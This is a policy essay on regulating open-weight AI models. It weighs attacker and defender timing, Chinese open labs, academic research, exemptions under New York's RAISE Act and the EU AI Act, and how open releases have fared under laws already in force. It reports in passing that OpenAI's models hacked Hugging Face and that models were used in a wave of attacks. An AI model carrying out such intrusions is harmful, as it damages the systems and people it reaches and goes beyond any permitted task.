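Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models may depend on how quickly defenders can deliver fixes. An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get it onto every user's computer. The Firefox experiment showed how a model can be used to exploit delays in that last step. A company that delivers fixes within hours would benefit more from open models than one that takes weeks, and hospitals and public utilities often take much longer.

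Outside safety researchers benefit more clearly from open weights. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's permission or service. Much of the university research that depends on weights could use a model some months behind the frontier. The benefit to research is therefore a strong reason not to restrict open weights in general, but a weaker reason to exempt the first open model with a dangerous new ability.

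### If foreign laboratories keep publishing

Opponents of covering open models reply that an American law can't prevent open models from catching up, because the open-weight laboratories closest to the frontier are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. If Congress stopped American laboratories from publishing weights tomorrow, the gap between closed models and the best open one would not change.

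The law would, however, change which open models people use. The technology companies that signed July's open-weights letter warned that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Many users have already moved. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Mozilla reports that eight of its ten most used models in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models, so these figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

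An American business that lost access to domestic open models would probably find a Chinese one cheaper than a closed American one. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can offer an open model, and that competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could already be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

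This argument is stronger against a ban by one country than against a rule that only delays the most capable releases for testing, because most users would wait a month for a good American model. It also assumes that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing their models' weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights until security partners had examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover both countries' open laboratories, though neither government has much reason to act first.

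A ban on publishing weights would also leave more power with the few companies that sell closed models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology that they can't inspect or change. It cites more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama as a sign that people adapt models when they have the weights. A slowdown that covered everyone would limit the closed companies' technical lead, but a ban on publishing would still send them the open laboratories' customers.

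The same commentary argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, a claim that the hacking results of 2026 have made outdated. But it allows for outside evaluations before release and a written decision that takes the known risks into account. Some opponents of a ban could therefore support covering open models if the law required tests but not permission.

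### Time for academics to catch up

A slower frontier could help academics, even if it came with some restrictions, because their findings would go out of date more slowly. Suppose a university group needs 18 months to obtain a model, run its experiments and publish. At today's pace, its paper describes models that are 18 months of progress out of date. If the frontier moved at half speed, the paper would be behind by only as much progress as now happens in nine months, and its findings would more often apply to the models people were using.

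A slowdown would also make it easier for universities to afford relevant experiments. When the frontier moves quickly, cheaper training only lets academics reproduce models that companies have already surpassed. If it moved more slowly, a public consortium could get closer to current models without a larger budget.

Whether a slowdown helps academics depends on how the law treats open-weight models. If the law exempts them, academics keep receiving new models while closed companies wait. This helps academics until open models become the frontier and again advance faster than academics can study them. If the law stops laboratories from releasing weights, academics have more time but fewer new models to study. Company researchers would still have the newest models, and could end up further ahead of university researchers than before.

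Covering only the most capable open models would be a reasonable compromise for most academic groups, whose hardware can't run those models anyway. It would do more harm to researchers who use shared facilities to study the largest models or who want to know why new abilities appear at the frontier.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. More private tests would narrow the three-to-eight-month range. Researchers could learn about d by watching what happens to open models when a closed company makes distillation harder, as Anthropic tried to do in October. Investigators could record which models attackers used, which would make a later wave of attacks easier to interpret than Black October. But nobody can know whether Chinese laboratories would keep publishing until they decide.

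People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about the law. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence of unacceptable risk. Someone who worries more about irreversible mistakes would want evidence of safety before release. Both could accept that a model has, say, a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it.

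They might also disagree about whether it is worse that open weights give dangerous abilities to people nobody has chosen or checked, or that closed models give a few companies control over a technology everyone else may need. Americans who fear depending on China more than on American AI companies will judge a US ban differently from a European university, which has no vote in either country.

In the illustration, slowing only closed laboratories delays the frontier by six months if open ones are independent. People may disagree about whether six months would be enough to make AI meaningfully safer, which is a factual question. They may also disagree about how much medical progress, income and scientific discovery people should give up for a modest improvement in safety. Measuring the gap more accurately won't settle that second disagreement, because it is about values.

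## Exemptions, and the record under laws already in force

A legislature that wants to cover the most capable open models without restricting other researchers has to say who or what is exempt. It can exempt certain institutions, activities or kinds of release. It can also offer a safe harbor, which protects developers from liability or penalties if they meet stated conditions. New York and the European Union have put some of these ideas into legislation, and their wording shows where exemptions tend to go wrong.

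### Exempting universities

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". New York has since brought its definitions closer to California's, so a university would need to check the amended text. California's SB 53 has no similar exemption.

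If a New York university trained a model above the compute threshold on a public supercomputer, studied it, and published the weights with a paper, the exemption would mean it did not have to write a safety framework or report incidents. If the university later sold the model to hospitals, the words "to the extent" in the exemption would probably bring those sales back under the law. A nonprofit such as the Allen Institute would not be exempt for the same project, because it isn't a college.

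A company might try to use the exemption by training its model through a university partner. The June text dealt with one version of this. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a model and kept none, the new owner took over its duties. But a company could instead give a university $200 million for a training run, let the university keep the rights, and take an exclusive license to sell the model. The university wouldn't have transferred full rights, so the company could argue that it isn't the developer. The state could reply that building a product for a sponsor isn't academic research, but it would have to discover the arrangement first.

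A legislature could close this gap by treating an exclusive licensee as the developer. Extending that rule to every major funder would go too far, because it would cover a foundation that paid for a university's model and asked for nothing in return.

### Exempting research

The EU AI Act exempts research as an activity. It doesn't apply to a model "specifically developed and put into service" for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Putting a model into service means supplying it for its first use, including the developer's own use.

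*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, University of Tübingen, 2025) argues that this wording protects research inside a laboratory but not its publication. The Act treats making a model available on the European market as a separate step, which can include offering it as a free download. Leading machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, so a researcher who follows normal practice could lose the exemption. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but publishing the model can end that exemption too.

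A student in Munich who trains a language model and tests it on her department's computers can rely on the EU AI Act's research exemption. If she posts the weights on Hugging Face and the model is large enough to count as general-purpose, she may become a provider with duties under the Act. The Act's fines can apply to public bodies such as universities as well as companies.

There is a good argument that she hasn't. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and EU guidance on product law says that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't normally qualify. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, also say that the duties on general-purpose models don't apply to people who develop or use them for scientific research. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and applies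 to public authorities, so "commercial" probably includes any professional activity.

That reading seems strained for one student's thesis but more plausible for a university that publishes a new model every year with corporate partners. No court has decided the question, and Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to target research organizations first. They worry more that university lawyers may advise against publishing because the law is unclear. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed issuing guidance on the research exemptions, though mainly with medical AI in mind.

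The exemption could also help a company that never publishes anything. A company could keep its best model in-house for a year, have it design the next one, and call this research, because the recitals exempt systemic-risk models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. Supporters of limits on automated AI research want to control exactly this kind of work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. The recitals exempt purely internal processes only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others. A regulator could argue that building the next product is essential to selling it, but the text doesn't settle this.

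### Exempting open-source releases

The EU also exempts developers of general-purpose models from some of the Act's paperwork if they publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free license. The license must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". The Act doesn't require developers to release their training data, so an open-weight model can qualify.

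Suppose an American nonprofit publishes a 30-billion-weight model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people do almost anything with it. The nonprofit doesn't have to appoint a representative in Europe or write technical documentation for the EU's AI Office or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of its training data. These duties are manageable if the laboratory kept good records of its data and difficult otherwise.

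A university that publishes a model's weights for research use only would not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the license forbids other uses. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could strengthen their claim to the research exemption by labeling a model as intended only for scientific research. But they note that a general-purpose model with such a limit would no longer qualify as open source. A researcher could therefore give up the open-source exemption and still not qualify for the research exemption.

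The open-source exemption "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", so a university whose model fell into that category would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, just as Google does. This limit makes sense if the law's purpose is to prevent disasters, since a free license doesn't make a model any safer. But it means the exemption would not help an academic consortium trying to study models close to the frontier.

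A rich company can use the exemption as easily as a poor one. It could train a model just below the systemic-risk threshold, publish it under a free license, and make its money from something else. The Commission's guidelines deny the exemption to developers that charge for the model, but not to every developer that benefits indirectly. Nvidia, for example, publishes the Nemotron models and earns most of its income from chips. Such a strategy gives the public a free model, and the company still has to meet the copyright and training-data duties, though some would call it a loophole.

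### Safe harbors

The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan proposes a safe harbor that would give companies antitrust protection if they published "capable open-weight versions" of their models on "a predictable schedule", once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American companies now publish open models irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one.

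Under this plan, two companies could share evidence about a distillation campaign without fearing an antitrust lawsuit, and a startup could design a product knowing when a better American model would arrive. A university that publishes its own model would get no legal protection from the plan, because it rarely has antitrust problems.

A company could exploit the arrangement by publishing a model too weak to compete with its paid service. A law could prevent this by requiring each open model to be no more than, say, 12 months behind the company's best one. The law would also need a rule for models that fail their risk evaluation. A company that kept its antitrust protection after failing would benefit from the failure, because it could cooperate with its rivals and publish nothing. Losing the protection would give it a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass. A reasonable compromise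 would be to give the company a few months to publish a safer model instead.

Open laboratories would gain more from a safe harbor against liability. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defense against some injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. That defense could protect a university that met the standard, but not one that couldn't afford certification. Companies might also look for the most lenient certifier. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed another kind of safe harbor, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. It would help academics who study closed models, and companies could offer it without waiting for a new law.

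### What open-source developers changed in California

Open-source developers recently persuaded California lawmakers to rewrite a clause in the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, because it didn't fit their work (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, come from volunteers and may have no central accounts.

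The original law defined an operating system provider as a person or entity that "develops, licenses, or controls" the software. That could include a volunteer who wrote a small part of it. A follow-up bill, AB 1856, limits the law to complete consumer products, not components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a license that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado made a similar change that explicitly excludes code repositories, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS.

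Developers also objected to a clause in California's AI Transparency Act, which requires labels on AI-generated content. GitHub, the code-hosting company, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs asked for changes to SB 1000, a bill amending that act. As drafted, the bill would have required developers to revoke the license of a user who failed to meet certain obligations. Open-source licenses are usually irrevocable, so people can build on the software without fear of losing it. The coalition asked lawmakers to let developers tell users about good practice in their documentation instead, as an EU code does. Anyone who modified and deployed a system would still have to follow the law directly.

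Slater concludes that open projects shouldn't be exempt from regulation, but that their duties should reflect their "actual knowledge and control". This is a good principle for a bill such as the SAFE AI Act, where it is unclear whether the liability rule covers modified models. SB 1047's sponsor accepted a similar limit on shutdowns. Slater also points out that open-source communities need lawyers and engineers who can spot these problems while a bill is still being considered, and many small projects have neither.

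A compromise on frontier AI would be harder than the one on age checks. California could exempt Linux without weakening its law much, because most children use phones and computers from a few large companies. But an exemption for every freely licensed AI model could cover the models that worry lawmakers most. A company could also release its product under such a license just to avoid the law, though it would then have to let competitors copy the product.

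### The laws now in force

Some frontier AI laws have already taken effect, so predictions are not the only evidence. The three state laws are nearly identical in their definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's law was originally quite different. The June 2025 version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment explained at the time. Gov. Kathy Hochul approved the bill on the condition that it be amended, and lawmakers passed the amendment in early 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

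Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit each year. California lawmakers added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

| Law | In force | Main duty around a release | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No |
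| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus yearly audits for large developers | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Documentation, and risk evaluations for systemic-risk models | Yes, the Commission can restrict access |

The European rules have the strongest enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance (King & Spalding, *EU & UK AI Round-up*, 2025).

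In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in the three states because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as partly a way to gather evidence for later laws. They also say California still has choices to make as it implements the law, including which companies it should cover. The law's effects on smaller developers could therefore change.

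### What happened to open releases

As of early December 2026, no open laboratory appears to have said publicly that it stopped, delayed, moved or restricted a release because of SB 53 or the EU's duties on general-purpose models. Several developers have restricted or delayed open models, but they gave other reasons.

| Developer | What it did | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Withheld Llama models that can read images from users in the EU | From 2024, before the duties began | Unpredictable European regulation |
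| Tencent | Published HunyuanImage 3.0 under a license that excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | September 2025 | None in the license |
| Z.ai | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks | August 2026 | The model's hacking ability |
| Meta | Kept its Muse Wonder model closed | October 2026 | Safety and capabilities |

Tencent's license, which excludes the EU, is the closest thing to a documented effect of the EU rules on an open release. But the company had used the same exclusion for a language model in November 2024, nine months before the duties began. The exclusion also covers the UK, which has no equivalent of the AI Act but has very similar data protection law. Concern about privacy rules would fit these facts at least as well as concern about the AI Act.

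Other developers kept publishing their models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models three days after the European duties began, and Mistral published Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, under the Apache license in December 2025. Chinese laboratories also kept publishing. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that about 190 organizations had joined a new EU code on marking AI-generated content, but no Chinese laboratory had signed it. The same article describes European companies switching to Chinese open-weight models because they cost less and because the US government had shown in June that it could cut off access to American ones.

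The best systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a research center on AI policy. GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each reached Europe at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to find the most likely reason for any difference. About 11% arrived late or not at all in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK.

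Of the 68 such cases in the two places together, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the sample reached the EU or the UK late. GovAI's findings suggest that privacy law mattered much more than the AI Act, although Markeviciute (2026) reported for Euronews that companies often mention the Act when they explain why Europeans have to wait.

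The study has limits that matter for open models. Only one of the four companies, Meta, had made open weights central to its strategy, and the sample leaves out Mistral, the Chinese laboratories and every university. The study measures delays relative to the United States, so it would miss a model that a company decided not to publish anywhere. It also ends before the Commission could fine anyone. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

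### Meta in Europe

Meta had the highest rate of late or missing EU releases in GovAI's sample, at about 26%. The company said in July 2024 that it wouldn't offer its next image-reading Llama models there. Its main complaint was that it couldn't tell how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data. The licenses for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then withheld rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, so researchers there could find the files but had no permission to use them.

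In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show they are complying with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, said Europe was on the wrong path. The Act still applies to Meta, and the company has signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content.

Meta's approach to open weights then changed several times in 2026. It kept the first Muse Spark closed, but in August it published the weights of Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. In early September it hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

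In October Meta launched Muse Wonder as a closed model and, three days later, published the weights of a less capable one, Muse Spark Open. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company would generally not open-source its most powerful models, because of "both safety and capabilities". The Next Web's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) points out that the AI Act makes the same division, since its open-source exemption covers weaker models but not those with systemic risk.

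The match doesn't show that the law caused Meta's decision. Wang didn't mention the Act. If Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, Meta has the main duties whether it sells access in Europe or publishes the weights there. Some duties, such as tracking serious incidents, are harder for a publisher of weights, which could have counted against an open release. But Meta could have published the weights and excluded Europeans, as it had done with Llama. It withheld them from everyone, so European law alone is a poor explanation, and Meta may simply want to sell its best model.

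### Apertus

Apertus, the Swiss model, is the best example of academics building a large open model with the AI Act in mind. In July 2025 its developers promised to release it in late summer, and they released it on 2 September, a month after the Act's duties for such models began. They published the weights, the code, the methods for preparing the training data, and intermediate versions, all under open terms. Switzerland isn't in the EU, but the Act applies to foreign developers that make models available in the EU.

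The rules affected how the model was trained. Many websites use a file to tell AI companies' crawlers not to collect their pages. The Apertus team applied these requests, as they stood in January 2025, even to pages that others had collected in earlier years. This removed about 8% of the English text. The team deleted email addresses and some other personal information from the rest. It also left some tokens out of the error calculation during training to make the model less likely to memorize long passages and repeat them word for word. The team published the model with a summary of the training data and a document explaining how it had followed the EU's code of practice.

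Apertus shows that a university project can meet the EU's ordinary duties and publish on time. Compliance was still a burden, though part of it was voluntary, because applying new opt-out requests to old data goes further than the law clearly requires. The project had public money, a national supercomputer and dozens of researchers, so a small group could find the same work much harder. Its training compute was 63% of the systemic-risk threshold, so the team never faced the heavier duties, and a larger successor would better test whether a university project can meet them.

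### Predictions of harm

Some critics expect larger effects than these. Engine, a group that represents startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that the shared state rules may suit the biggest developers but will still affect startups that build on their models. This could plausibly happen if, for instance, a developer passed its costs on to customers. That possibility is a reason to expect harm, but it doesn't show that any has occurred.

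Wernick and Meding put the chance that the AI Act will influence research above 50%, though "influence" could include anything from an extra form to a canceled project. They base this estimate on the EU's 2018 privacy law, which caused difficulties for medical research that became clear only gradually. The comparison suggests that an absence of visible problems in the AI Act's first year or two isn't very reassuring.

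A survey in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* comes closer to direct evidence. One-third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations, while 60% said they hadn't. The developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks. Their answers were about product features, so the survey doesn't show how many would have published a model's weights.

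### Why the record is weak evidence about licensing

Supporters of stricter bills may point out that open releases continued after SB 53 took effect. The trouble is that the law covered few of them, if any. Suppose a law really delays a share s of the open releases it covers. The probability that all n of the covered releases come out on time anyway is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If the law delays a quarter of the releases it covers, and it covers 20, the chance of seeing no delays is only 0.3%, so a record without delays would be strong evidence against a large effect. If it covers two, the chance is 56%. If it covers no open releases, the record will show no delays to them, whatever effect the law would have had on releases it covered. Most of the open-weight models that academics use took far less compute than the American threshold, so California's record is close to this last case.

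The laws also require much less than the new bills would. Under them, a developer can publish a transparency report and release its model the same day. The MONITOR Act would make it wait for approval, and the SAFE AI Act draft might make it limit how fast its models improve. None of the state laws in the table requires either. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act came closest to controlling releases, but New York removed that part before it took effect. CSIS finds more broadly that the most demanding state proposals failed while those resembling existing industry practice became law, so the surviving laws are the ones least likely to stop a release.

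In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that the law hasn't been a heavy burden for OpenAI, but it is poor evidence about a nonprofit, which has fewer lawyers and would find the same extra duty harder to meet.

The record is more useful for judging the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, which also relies on transparency and incident reports. Nothing in the first eleven months of SB 53 suggests that such duties would drive an open laboratory out of business. The evidence is thin even for this tier, because most of the developers that have had to comply are large companies.

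The federal government's actions in June 2026 are probably a better guide than any of these laws to how officials would use stronger powers. GovAI found that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it offered to selected users. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. But those controls applied to closed models, so they are only a partial guide to how officials would treat open weights.

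The EU could provide the first direct evidence of how these laws affect open-weight models, because the Commission can now restrict models and the lower European threshold covers more of them. If the Commission orders changes to a systemic-risk model that has already been published, other open laboratories will learn what European regulators expect of a developer that can't recall a model it has released.
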